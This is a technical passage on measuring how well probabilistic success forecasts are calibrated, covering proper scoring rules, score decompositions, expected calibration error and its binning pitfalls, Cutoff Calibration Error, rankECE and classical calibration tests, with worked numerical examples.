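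The Brier score, by contrast, can barely penalize large relative errors in forecasts of rare events. Suppose a drone crashes on 1% of its flights. Forecasting a 99.9% chance of success understates the crash risk tenfold, but raises the expected Brier score by less than 1%, from 0.00990 to 0.00998. The expected logarithmic score rises by a quarter, from 0.056 to 0.070. Serafini and colleagues also point out that, for an event with a chance below 50%, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above twice the true probability. Forecasting no risk of a crash would therefore have a better expected score than forecasting a 2.5% risk.

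An honest forecast of 1% still beats both of the others, so *The problem with the Brier score* goes too far when it concludes from such cases that nobody can trust the score to pick the better of two forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a critic of the logarithmic score, the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable to treat a mistaken zero as "an unforgivable sin". Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, raises the practical objection that a single wrongly recorded outcome can have a large effect on the average. In a set of 200 tasks, if the grader marks one success as a failure after a forecast of 99.99%, the error adds 0.046 to the mean logarithmic score but at most 0.005 to the mean Brier score.

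The gain G from a success and the loss L from a failure can determine which score to use, because they set the operator's threshold for acting, a predicted chance of success of L / (G + L). Every proper score is a weighted average of the losses from decisions at all such thresholds, with G and L scaled to a fixed sum. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights a threshold t in proportion to 1 / (t(1 − t)), so the thresholds from 99% to 99.9% together get slightly more weight than those from 50% to 90%.

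An operator who earns $1 from a success and loses $500 from a failure has a threshold of 99.8%, so the forecasts need to be accurate at the very top of the scale. The logarithmic score suits rare, expensive failures like these if people recheck the grading of failures that followed extreme forecasts. The Brier score is safer when the thresholds vary widely or the grading is unreliable. The spherical score suits cases where overstating the chance of a rare event does more harm than understating it. Machete's example is extreme inflation, where a forecast that is too high could set off panic buying.

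If the tester knows the operator's threshold, the profit at that threshold is more informative than any general score. If not, the tester can plot the average loss at every threshold in a Murphy diagram. A forecaster whose curve is lower everywhere scores better under every proper scoring rule. The curves of the 200-task agent and a constant forecast of 55% cross, since the agent earned $10 more than the constant forecast when a failure cost $2 and $20 less when it cost $3.

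### The parts of the Brier score

On the 200 tasks, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 for the 90% forecasts and 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.28 for the 60% forecasts. The agent's Brier score is therefore 0.265. Always forecasting the base rate of 55% would score 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The agent does worse than this, although its AUROC of 0.65 shows that it ranks the tasks better than chance.

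A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains why. It groups the tasks by forecast and compares each group's success rate with the forecast and with the base rate. Averaged over all tasks,

Brier score = (forecast − group's success rate)² − (group's success rate − base rate)² + base rate × (1 − base rate)

The three parts are miscalibration, discrimination and base-rate uncertainty. Both of the agent's forecasts are 20 points too high, so its miscalibration is 0.2² = 0.040. The groups' success rates of 70% and 40% are each 15 points from the base rate, so its discrimination is 0.15² = 0.0225. The whole sum is

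0.265 = 0.040 − 0.0225 + 0.2475

The agent's miscalibration worsens its score more than its discrimination improves it. Recalibrated forecasts of 70% and 40% would score 0.225, better than the constant forecast.

Forecasters often report this comparison as skill, which is 1 minus the ratio of the score to the base-rate score. The agent's skill is 1 − 0.265 / 0.2475, or −7%, and perfect recalibration would raise it to 9%. The base rate is a slightly unfair standard because nobody knows it exactly until the test is over, but any constant forecast between 42% and 68% would also have beaten the agent on this record.

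A leading weather model also scored worse than the base rate because its forecasts were miscalibrated. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, scored 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger, using a score where lower is better. The forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts scored 0.266, while the base rate alone would have scored 0.244. Their discrimination was 0.044, higher than the 0.032 of a reference forecast based on past climate, but their miscalibration was 0.066, so the climate forecast had the better score, 0.234.

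### When every forecast is different

Murphy's formula works well when there are only a few distinct forecasts. If every task has a different forecast, each group contains one task and has a success rate of 0 or 1. As Lane points out, discrimination then cancels base-rate uncertainty, and miscalibration equals the entire score. Testers usually put similar forecasts into bins, but then the parts no longer add up exactly to the score, and their values depend on the choice of bins.

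The 2020 paper by Dimitriadis and colleagues replaces the bins with isotonic regression, which finds the recalibrated forecasts that best fit the outcomes without ever falling as the original forecasts rise. They call the method CORP. It works as follows:

1. Sort the tasks by forecast, and start with the success rate at each distinct forecast.
2. Where a success rate is lower than the one before it, merge the two groups and use their joint success rate. Repeat until the rates never fall.
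3. Score the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts and the base rate with the same rule.
4. Subtract the recalibrated score from the original score to get miscalibration, and from the base-rate score to get discrimination. The base-rate score itself is the uncertainty.

Suppose five tasks have forecasts of 20%, 40%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the second, fourth and fifth succeed. The success rates start as 0%, 100%, 0%, 100% and 100%. The third is lower than the second, so both are replaced by their average, 50%, and the recalibrated forecasts are 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. The Brier score is 0.15 for the original forecasts, 0.10 for the recalibrated ones and 0.24 for the base rate. Miscalibration is therefore 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, and discrimination is 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14.

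CORP agrees with Murphy's formula whenever success rates rise with the forecasts, as they do in the 200 tasks. The two can differ when tasks with higher forecasts succeed less often. For the earlier forecaster who stated 40% for the better tasks and 70% for the worse ones, Murphy's formula gives a discrimination of 0.0225 because the two groups have different success rates. CORP gives zero because it merges them into one group with a 55% success rate.

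Miscalibration and discrimination are never negative under CORP, and the method extends to any proper score. For instance, the agent's logarithmic score of 0.759 decomposes into 0.117 − 0.046 + 0.688. The agent also scores worse than the constant forecast under this rule.

In the five-task example, the recalibrated forecasts of 0% and 100% fit the few outcomes far too closely. Because miscalibration can't be negative, chance alone also tends to push it above zero, even for calibrated forecasts. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, recalibrate with a straight line instead. A line can miss a curved pattern of errors, but it overfits less and its sampling error is easier to work out. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) connects the miscalibration part, under a suitable loss, to the likelihood-ratio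 statistic, which can form the basis of a formal calibration test.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, divide the score left after recalibration into a part due to information the forecast left out and a part due to uncertainty that remains even when the forecaster uses all the available information. The calibrated 70% forecasts for the 100 deliveries, where short trips succeeded 96% of the time and long trips 44%, have a Brier score of 0.21. Giving short and long trips the same forecast accounts for 0.26² = 0.0676, and the other 0.1424 would remain even if the forecaster took trip length into account. Recalibration can't reduce either part, because it treats all 70% forecasts alike. In practice, the tester needs a good estimate of each task's chance of success to separate the two parts.

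### Calibration and task difficulty

Miscalibrated forecasts can still get a good Brier score if they discriminate well or the tasks are easy. Among the solar-flare forecasts, those from the Royal Observatory of Belgium scored 0.172, better than the Korean agency's 0.184, but their miscalibration was twice as large (0.014 against 0.007). The score also doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low.

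Scores from different sets of tasks are even harder to interpret. Hoessly simulated forecasts of osteoporosis and smoking, using data in which 7% of people had osteoporosis and 26% smoked. Osteoporosis forecasts that were all ten points too high scored 0.064, which is better than the 0.168 scored by perfect smoking forecasts. The same thing can happen when the base rates match. In two simulations with a base rate of 50%, forecasts with random errors of up to 20 points scored 0.179 when the true chances were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, while perfect forecasts scored 0.200 when the true chances were closer to 50%.

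Skill relative to the base rate also depends on the share of tasks that succeed. The Brier score is a weighted average of the mean penalty on successes and the mean penalty on failures, with weights equal to how common each outcome is. For the 200-task agent, these means are 0.065 and 0.51, which gives 0.55 × 0.065 + 0.45 × 0.51 = 0.265. If the agent moved to easier work where 80% of tasks succeed, and its forecasts for successes and for failures each kept the same distribution, its score would fall to 0.154, against a base-rate score of 0.16. Its skill would rise from −7% to 4% even though it would be no better at telling successes from failures.

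Even a perfect forecaster can have a skill score close to zero if all tasks have nearly the same chance of success, because its forecasts then barely improve on the base rate. In Hoessly's osteoporosis simulation, perfect forecasts beat the base rate by only 0.011.

### Comparing two forecasters on the same tasks

These problems mostly disappear when two forecasters predict the same tasks. The tester subtracts one forecaster's penalty from the other's on each task and averages the differences. With n independent tasks and a standard deviation s of the differences, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference is the average ± 1.96 × s / √n.

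Suppose a rival had stated 70%, before the outcomes, wherever the agent stated 90%, and 40% wherever it stated 60%.

| Agent's forecast | Outcome | Tasks | Agent's penalty | Rival's penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Success | 70 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 90% | Failure | 30 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 60% | Success | 40 | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.20 |
| 60% | Failure | 60 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

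The average difference is 0.040, with a 95% interval from 0.014 to 0.066, so the rival is better. Treating the two sets of penalties as unrelated samples would widen the interval to between −0.002 and 0.082 and leave the result in doubt. If the data include repeated runs of the same task, the tester should again resample whole tasks.

The comparison with the constant 55% forecast is less clear. The agent's score on these 200 tasks is worse by 0.0175, but the interval runs from −0.014 to 0.049, so the tasks are too few to show that the agent would do worse in general. Serafini and colleagues recommend accepting "no preference" as a result in such cases, since the tester then knows to collect more data or to treat the forecasters as roughly equal.

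Testing forecasts of rare failures takes a great many tasks. In one of their examples, two forecasters give each of 10,000 map cells a chance of an earthquake, one stating 0.1% and the other a third of that. The first forecast implies 10 cells with an earthquake and the second about 3. The interval favours the first forecaster only if there are more than 12 such cells, and the second only if there are fewer than 2. If the true chance is 0.1%, about four in five such tests favour neither. The limits are the same for the Brier and logarithmic scores, so using the logarithmic score doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

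Each forecaster's score should depend only on its own forecasts and the outcomes. Earthquake researchers also used a betting score, in which forecasters shared a pot according to how much probability each had put on the outcome. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with three or more forecasters. If the others' forecasts are too high on average, a forecaster can gain by stating a lower probability than it believes.

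Dimitriadis and Puke extend paired comparison to the parts of the score, with tests for whether two forecasters differ in miscalibration or in discrimination. They compared US inflation forecasts from professional forecasters and from a survey of consumers. The overall scores usually didn't differ significantly, and the two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the professionals had significantly better discrimination. In their data on the volatility of stock-index futures, a model that failed a calibration test scored significantly better than one that passed it. An operator who chose between those models on the calibration test alone would have picked the less accurate one.

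## Measuring the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies

The miscalibration part of the Brier score combines all of a forecaster's errors into one number in squared units. For the agent in the 200-task example, it was 0.040. That number doesn't show which forecasts were wrong or whether they were too high or too low, but a reliability diagram does. The expected calibration error (ECE) gives the average size of the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, in percentage points.

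### Drawing the diagram

For the 200 tasks, the tester proceeds as follows:

1. Group the tasks by stated probability, which gives 100 tasks at 90% and 100 at 60%.
2. Compute the success rate in each group, here 70% and 40%.
3. Plot one point per group, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the success rate on the vertical axis.
4. Draw the diagonal, where the two are equal.
5. Add error bars to the points, and a bar chart below them of how many tasks received each forecast.

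Both points lie 20 percentage points below the diagonal, so the agent is overconfident at both levels. The standard error of a success rate s measured on n independent tasks is √(s(1 − s)/n). The 95% error bars therefore run from 61% to 79% and from 30% to 50%, and neither reaches the diagonal.

The ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each group weighted by its share of the tasks:

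ECE = sum over groups of (share of tasks) × |success rate − average forecast|

The agent's ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. Because the ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. The earlier forecaster who stated 40% for the better tasks and 70% for the worse ones has an ECE of 0.30, half from forecasts that were too low and half from forecasts that were too high. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, split the ECE into an overconfident and an underconfident part, which are 0.20 and 0 for the agent and 0.15 each for the other forecaster.

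Software written for classifiers may compute a different quantity and also call it expected calibration error (ECE). Lane notes that the most common version uses only the probability of the likelier outcome, so a 20% forecast of success becomes an 80% forecast of failure. Suppose a system forecasts an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and 70 succeed, then forecasts 20% on each of another 100 and 10 succeed. Both forecasts are ten percentage points too high. The classifier version treats all 200 as 80% forecasts and counts 160 as correct (70 successes and 90 failures). Since 160 is 80% of 200, the ECE is zero. Testers of success forecasts should therefore group them by the predicted probability of success.

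### Choosing bins

A robot that forecasts from 1,000 simulated runs can give 1,001 different probabilities, so testers group similar forecasts into bins and compare each bin's success rate with its average forecast. Lane recommends plotting each success rate at that average rather than at the middle of the bin. If the forecasts in a bin from 80% to 100% are nearly all 98%, and 98% of the tasks succeed, plotting the success rate at 90% would wrongly make the robot look eight percentage points too cautious.

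Equal-width bins divide the scale into ranges of the same size, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Some may hold almost no tasks, as *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) points out, and their success rates are then mostly noise. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of tasks, but they can separate tasks that have the same forecast. If a tester divides the 200 tasks into three equal-count bins, the lowest bin includes 67 of the 100 tasks forecast at 60%. The order of the file determines which 67, and the bin's success rate could be anything from 10% to 60%. Language models tend to repeat round numbers, so it is safer to keep all their tasks with the same forecast in one bin.

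A small change in the number of bins can greatly change a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different diagrams. The ten-bin diagram had a sharp upward spike at a forecast of about 25%, caused by a bin that held few forecasts.

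### Hidden errors and false alarms

Binning can make the ECE too low or too high, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that an estimate must allow for both errors.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is too low when opposite errors cancel inside a bin. Suppose an agent states 81% for 100 tasks, of which 95 succeed, and 89% for another 100, of which 75 succeed. Each forecast is 14 points off. In a bin from 80% to 90%, the average forecast and the success rate are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With bins half as wide, the two groups fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.14. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE on the same data, because opposite errors that canceled in the original bin may now be counted separately.

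It is too high because of chance, even for a perfect forecaster. Suppose the forecasts are spread evenly over ten equal-width bins with m tasks in each. In a bin where the chance of success is p, the success rate varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/m). A roughly normal quantity lies on average √(2/π), or 0.80, standard deviations from its mean. The average of √(p(1 − p)) over all values of p is π/8, or 0.39. The expected ECE is therefore about

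0.80 × 0.39 / √m = 0.31 / √m

With 100 tasks, m is 10 and the perfect forecaster gets an ECE of about 0.10. With 1,000 tasks, m is 100 and the ECE is about 0.03. Spreading the 1,000 tasks over 100 bins would raise it to 0.10 again. So two published ECEs are hard to compare unless the numbers of tasks and bins are similar. This effect doesn't account for the agent's 0.20, because a calibrated forecaster with the same two forecasts would average only about 0.03.

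*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the exact expected value of the squared version of the ECE for a perfect forecaster. It is K / (6n) for n tasks and K bins, none of them empty. Each bin adds the average of p(1 − p) within it, divided by n, regardless of how many tasks it holds. Bins near 50% therefore add more than bins near 0% or 100%, but bins add 1/(6n) on average, so doubling the number of bins doubles the error that a perfect forecaster appears to have.

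More data allow narrower bins. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, estimate that with n tasks, rounding forecasts into K bins adds an error of about 1/K, and sampling adds about √(K/n). The two errors balance when K is near the cube root of n, which suggests about five bins for 100 tasks and ten for 1,000. These numbers are rough because the argument leaves out constants. Dimitriadis and colleagues also find that the number of bins should grow with the cube root of n when each bin holds the same number of forecasts. They show that if the number of bins is fixed, the diagram generally stays biased no matter how many tasks the tester adds.

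Berta and colleagues' method avoids both the bins and the false alarms. It fits a recalibration curve to most of the tasks, say four fifths, and uses the curve only to guess whether each held-out forecast is too low or too high. Each held-out task counts as outcome minus forecast if the guess is "too low", and as forecast minus outcome if it is "too high". The tester repeats this until every task has been held out, then averages the results. For a perfect forecaster, the expected average is zero, whatever the curve. For any other forecaster, wrong guesses lower the result, so on average it does not exceed the true ECE. On the 200 tasks, the curve should mark every forecast as too high, which gives 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20. In tests with known calibration errors, the method was among the most accurate of 17 for two-outcome forecasts.

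### The isotonic reliability curve

CORP, the method that uses isotonic regression to split a score, also produces a reliability diagram without requiring a choice of bins. The diagram plots each recalibrated probability against the original forecast. It uses the same merging step as the score, called pool-adjacent-violators. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* describes a version in which the software returns to the lowest forecast after each merge and searches upwards again.

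Here is the calculation for six tasks:

| Stated probability | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After pooling 50% and 65% | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding 35% | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding 80% | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The task forecast at 50% succeeded and the one at 65% failed, so they are pooled at a rate of 1/2. That is lower than the rate of 1 at 35%, so the pool expands to include that task. The failure at 80% is then added too. The resulting curve is flat at 50% for forecasts from 35% to 80%, with straight lines down to 0 at 20% and up to 1 at 95%.

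Each flat stretch of the isotonic curve acts as a bin whose edges come from the data. In the Niamey forecasts from the European weather centre, one stretch covers every forecast from 40% to 81%, and rain fell on about 48% of those days. An 80% forecast was about 32 points too high, and a 40% forecast about eight points too low. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, the isotonic curve was closer to the true success rates than every binned diagram they tried, at every sample size. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) extends such curves to numerical outcomes, which would include completion times.

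The curve can never fall, so it has no spikes, but it understates the error when success rates fall as forecasts rise. For the forecaster who stated 40% for the better tasks and 70% for the worse ones, the flat line at 55% is 15 points from each forecast, but the true gaps are 30 points. The ends of the curve can also fit a single outcome too closely, as in the earlier five-task example.

The curve can be plotted with a consistency band or a confidence band. For a consistency band, the software simulates new outcomes many times, using the forecasts as the true probabilities, and recomputes the curve each time. The band lies around the diagonal and covers the middle 90% of the simulated values at each forecast. Where the original curve falls outside the band, it is farther from the diagonal than chance would usually put it if the forecasts were calibrated. For a confidence band, the software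 simulates outcomes from the recalibrated probabilities instead. This band lies around the original curve and shows a plausible range for the true success rates.

For the 200-task agent, the 90% consistency band runs from about 85% to 95% at the higher forecast and from 52% to 68% at the lower one. The observed frequencies, 70% and 40%, are far below those ranges. The confidence bands around these observed frequencies run from about 62% to 78% and from 32% to 48%. Both kinds of band apply to each forecast separately, so a curve with many points can fall outside a 90% band at some forecast even if the forecasts are calibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues also caution that the bands rely on the tasks being independent.

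### The dispute over the right measure

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, set two requirements for a calibration measure: testers should be able to estimate it from a finite sample, and a low value should guarantee that acting on the forecasts leads to little loss. The ECE meets only the second requirement.

The guarantee follows from the operator's threshold, t = L / (G + L), where G is the gain from a success and L the loss from a failure. If tasks with a given forecast succeed at rate s, accepting one earns (G + L)(s − t) more on average than declining it. The operator chooses wrongly only when t lies between the forecast and s, so the mistake costs at most (G + L) times the gap between the forecast and s. Averaged over all tasks, wrong choices therefore cost at most (G + L) × ECE per task. For the 200-task agent with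 G at $1 and L at $8, the threshold is 89%. The agent accepts the tasks it rated at 90% and loses $170, or 85 cents per task across all 200, while declining every task would have cost nothing. With an ECE of 0.20, the guaranteed limit is 0.20 × $9 = $1.80 per task.

The ECE is hard to estimate when no two forecasts are the same. Suppose 1,000 different forecasts all lie between 49% and 51%, and 500 tasks succeed. Every task may have had about a 50% chance of success, in which case the true ECE is nearly zero. Or the exact forecast may determine the outcome, so that tasks at 49.731% always succeed and tasks at 49.732% always fail, in which case the true ECE is about 0.50. Since no forecast appears twice, we can't tell from the record which case is true. Chatterjee and Barber state more generally that, for forecasts that can take any value around 50%, every estimator of the squared ECE is off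 by at least 0.125 on average for some pattern of outcomes, however large the sample. Ruling out such patterns requires an assumption, such as that success rates change smoothly with the forecast. The problem mostly disappears when a forecaster uses only a few values.

The ECE can also jump when forecasts barely change. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) want a measure that hardly changes when a forecast goes from 60% to 59.999%. Błasiok and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2023, called distance from calibration. It is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated, and testers can estimate it from data.

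Rossellini and colleagues illustrate a drawback of this stability with an example. Suppose 75 of 100 tasks will succeed. A forecaster that states 75% for every task is perfectly calibrated. If it instead states 74% for the 75 tasks that will succeed and 76% for the 25 that will fail, moving every forecast by one point restores calibration, so the distance to calibration is at most 0.01. But the ECE is 0.75 × 0.26 + 0.25 × 0.76 = 0.385, because every task at 74% succeeds and every task at 76% fails.

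With G at $1 and L at $3, the operator's threshold is 75%. The operator accepts the 25 failures, loses $75, and declines all 75 successes. Accepting only the tasks below 75% would have earned $75, so acting on the forecasts costs $150, or $1.50 per task. The distance from calibration is near zero, so the operator could not have predicted this loss from it. But the harm occurs only when the threshold falls between 74% and 76%. At any other threshold, the operator makes the same choices as with a constant forecast of 75%. Distance from calibration is therefore a reasonable measure of how far the forecasts are from calibrated ones, but a small distance doesn't reliably protect an operator whose threshold could be anywhere.

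### Cutoff Calibration Error

Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure between the two. Cutoff Calibration Error takes every range of forecasts, adds up outcome minus forecast for the tasks inside it, and divides by the total number of tasks. The largest result, ignoring its sign, is the error:

Cutoff = max over ranges I of |average of (Y − forecast) × 1[forecast in I]|

The bracket equals 1 for tasks in the range and 0 for the rest. In the example with 75 successes, a range containing only the 74% forecasts gives 0.75 × 0.26 = 0.195. For the agent that stated 81% and 89%, a range containing either forecast alone gives 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07, so the measure detects an error that did not show up at all in a ten-point bin.

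A tester can find the error without trying every range by sorting the tasks by forecast, keeping a running total of outcome minus forecast that starts at zero, subtracting the lowest total from the highest, and dividing by the number of tasks. If several tasks share a forecast, only the total after the last of them counts. For the six tasks in the isotonic example, the total peaks at 0.95 after the third task and falls to −0.50 after the fifth. The error is 1.45 / 6, or 0.24, and it comes from the forecasts of 65% and 80%, which were too high.

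The decision guarantee covers monotone rules, which have a single threshold and treat all forecasts on the same side of it alike. Acting on the forecasts at the operator's own threshold costs at most 2 × (G + L) × Cutoff more per task than the best such rule. In the example, that limit is 2 × $4 × 0.195 = $1.56, just above the actual loss of $1.50. Rossellini and colleagues defend the restriction to monotone rules by arguing that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

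The estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the pattern of outcomes. But the proven limit on that error is very loose, and guaranteeing an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence would require about 200,000 tasks. Chance also pushes this measure above zero. For a perfect forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly, the expected value is about 0.06 with 100 tasks and 0.02 with 1,000, somewhat less than for the ECE with ten bins.

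Bairaktari and colleagues object to the restriction. If forecasts alternate between too high and too low over many narrow ranges, no single range accumulates much error, so the Cutoff error stays small while the ECE is large. They also argue that the Cutoff error captures only a general upward or downward bias, not overconfidence at both ends of the scale. This second claim is too strong, because forecasts that are too high in the upper half and too low in the lower half produce a large error in each half.

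Bairaktari and colleagues' own solution changes what the operator does. They prove that if the operator acts on the exact forecast, no testable measure can cover every possible decision rule. If the operator first rounds each forecast down to, say, the nearest tenth, the ECE of the rounded forecasts limits the loss, and testers can estimate that ECE. Binned ECE therefore has a clear use, provided the operator and the tester use the same bins. They also propose Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, a new measure with soft bin edges that needs less data for the same kind of guarantee.

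### Comparing neighbouring forecasts

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE estimates the squared ECE without bins. It relies on the fact that chance errors in two independent outcomes are unrelated. If two tasks have the same forecast f and the same true success rate s, the expected product of their errors, (Y − f)(Y′ − f), is (s − f)². The noise averages out and the squared gap remains. With continuous forecasts exact matches are rare, so the method uses neighbours:

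1. Sort the tasks by forecast.
2. Multiply each task's error, outcome minus forecast, by the next task's error.
3. Add up the products and divide by the number of tasks.

The errors of the six tasks are −0.20, 0.65, 0.50, −0.65, −0.80 and 0.05. The five products of neighboring errors add up to 0.35, and dividing by 6 gives 0.058. When forecasts repeat, the tester averages the result over all possible orders of the tied tasks. For the 200-task agent, this gives 0.038, slightly below the Brier score's miscalibration part of 0.040, which includes a little noise.

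The expected rankECE is zero for a perfect forecaster at any sample size, and it never exceeds the true squared ECE for other forecasters. In one of Chatterjee and Barber's constructed cases, the forecasts alternate between 20 points too low and 20 points too high, switching 25 times across the scale. The true squared ECE is 0.04. Ten bins can detect at most 0.016 of it, while rankECE has an expected value of at least 0.038 with 10,000 tasks. Chatterjee and Barber also compared the measures on four language models that judge whether a product review is positive. RankECE stayed close to the reference value for all four, but the binned results depended heavily on the number of bins.

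The measure doesn't show which forecasts are wrong or whether they are too high or too low. Its square root is a root-mean-square gap, which is larger than the average gap when errors are uneven. It can't detect errors that change sign faster than the spacing between neighbouring forecasts. It removes the bias due to noise but not the noise itself. With 100 evenly spread forecasts, a perfect forecaster's result has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so it is often negative and can easily look like a 13-point gap. The decision guarantee is also weak in small samples. For rules with a single cutoff and 200 tasks, it allows a loss of 0.28 × (G + L) per task even when rankECE is zero.

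### Choosing a measure and what to report with it

Gopalan and Hu knew of no single measure that supports decisions, is easy to estimate, stays stable under small changes and extends beyond two outcomes. The choice of measure therefore depends on the forecasts and on how operators will use them.

| Situation | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster uses a few values, such as multiples of ten | ECE with one group per value | Number of tasks at each value, and the ECE expected by chance |
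| Forecasts are continuous, and the developer wants to find the errors | Isotonic curve | Consistency band and a histogram of the forecasts |
| Operators accept or decline tasks at unknown thresholds | Cutoff Calibration Error | The range of forecasts that produced it, the direction of the error, and the value expected by chance |
| Operators round forecasts before acting | ECE of the rounded forecasts | The rounding rule, and the ECE expected by chance |
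| The tester is comparing results from samples of different sizes | rankECE | Number of tasks and a confidence interval |

To find the value expected by chance, the tester keeps the forecasts, randomly draws a success or failure for each using its stated probability, and computes the measure on these simulated outcomes. The tester repeats this 1,000 times and reports the average beside the real value. A bootstrap interval can't replace this average, because resampling the tasks adds more noise to an ECE that is already too high.

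Every report should include the average forecast minus the base rate, which is easy to compute and shows whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average. It should also include a measure of discrimination, such as the AUROC, because the constant forecast of 55% gets a perfect zero for the ECE, the distance from calibration and the Cutoff error, even though it doesn't separate likely successes from likely failures.

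## Testing whether the gap exceeds chance, and how many tasks that takes

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster almost never gets a measured error of exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large an error chance alone would produce. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The tester then calculates the p-value, which is how often a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get a result at least as extreme as the real one. By convention, the tester rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below 5% and treats the result as evidence of miscalibration.

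### Classical tests on the 200 tasks

The simplest test compares the number of successes with the sum of the stated probabilities q. If the forecasts are calibrated and the tasks are independent, the number of successes has mean Σq and variance Σq(1 − q), so

z = (successes − Σq) / √Σq(1 − q)

should lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. The agent's forecasts add up to 90 + 60 = 150, and the variance is 9 + 24 = 33. With 110 successes, z is −40 / 5.74, or −7.0, which is far beyond what chance would produce.

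David Spiegelhalter's test, from 1986, uses the Brier score. A calibrated forecaster has an expected penalty of q(1 − q) on each task, which averages 0.165 for the agent's forecasts. The agent's real score was 0.265. For each task, the penalty minus its expected value equals (Y − q)(1 − 2q), which gives

z = Σ(Y − q)(1 − 2q) / √Σ(1 − 2q)²q(1 − q)

For the agent this is 20 / 2.59, or 7.7.

The 1980 Hosmer–Lemeshow test groups the tasks by forecast, squares the difference between observed and expected successes in each group, divides it by the variance of the group's success count, and adds up the results. The agent's two groups give 400/9 + 400/24, or about 61. With two groups and nothing fitted to the data, the statistic has two degrees of freedom, and it would exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time for a calibrated forecaster.

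All three tests reject the agent's forecasts, but each can miss some kinds of miscalibration. The table shows their results for the agent's record and three others from earlier examples, each with 100 tasks at each of the two forecasts.

| Forecasts and successes | Total, z | Spiegelhalter, z | Hosmer–Lemeshow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%: 70, 60%: 40 | −7.0 | 7.7 | 61 |
| 40%: 70, 70%: 40 | 0 | 8.7 | 80 |
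| 80%: 70, 20%: 10 | −3.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 81%: 95, 89%: 75 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 in one bin, 33 in two |

The test of the total misses opposite errors that cancel, as in the second row. Spiegelhalter's test weights each error by 1 − 2q, which is positive below 50% and negative above it. In the third row, the forecasts are ten percentage points too high on both sides of 50%, so the weighted errors cancel and the test misses them. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test misses opposite errors that cancel within a bin. If the tester puts the 81% and 89% forecasts into one bin, all three tests miss errors of 14 points.

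Another approach, which goes back to David Cox in 1958, tests whether a fitted correction improves the forecasts. Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, fit a straight line to the log odds, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

ln(corrected odds) = a + b × ln(stated odds)

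Calibrated forecasts have a = 0 and b = 1. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from using the fitted line, and for two outcomes the 5% limit is again 6.0. For the agent, a is −0.69, b is 0.70 and the statistic is 47. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and the negative intercept lowers the fitted probabilities. With only two forecast values, the line fits the success rates exactly, so the statistic is 2 × 200 times the miscalibration part of the logarithmic score, 0.117. With many forecast values, a straight line can miss errors that change sign several times along the scale.

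### Simulating a calibrated forecaster

The limits above rely on approximations that become inaccurate when few failures are expected. Suppose a system forecasts a 99% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, and 4 fail. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic for this group is 9.1, with a nominal p-value of 0.3%, but the exact chance of four or more failures is 1.8%.

Consistency resampling avoids such approximations and works with any measure of miscalibration. The tester simulates outcomes from the stated probabilities many times and recomputes the measure each time, as when finding the ECE expected by chance. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which each round also draws a new set of forecasts from the real ones, at random and with replacement. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the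 value from the actual outcomes.

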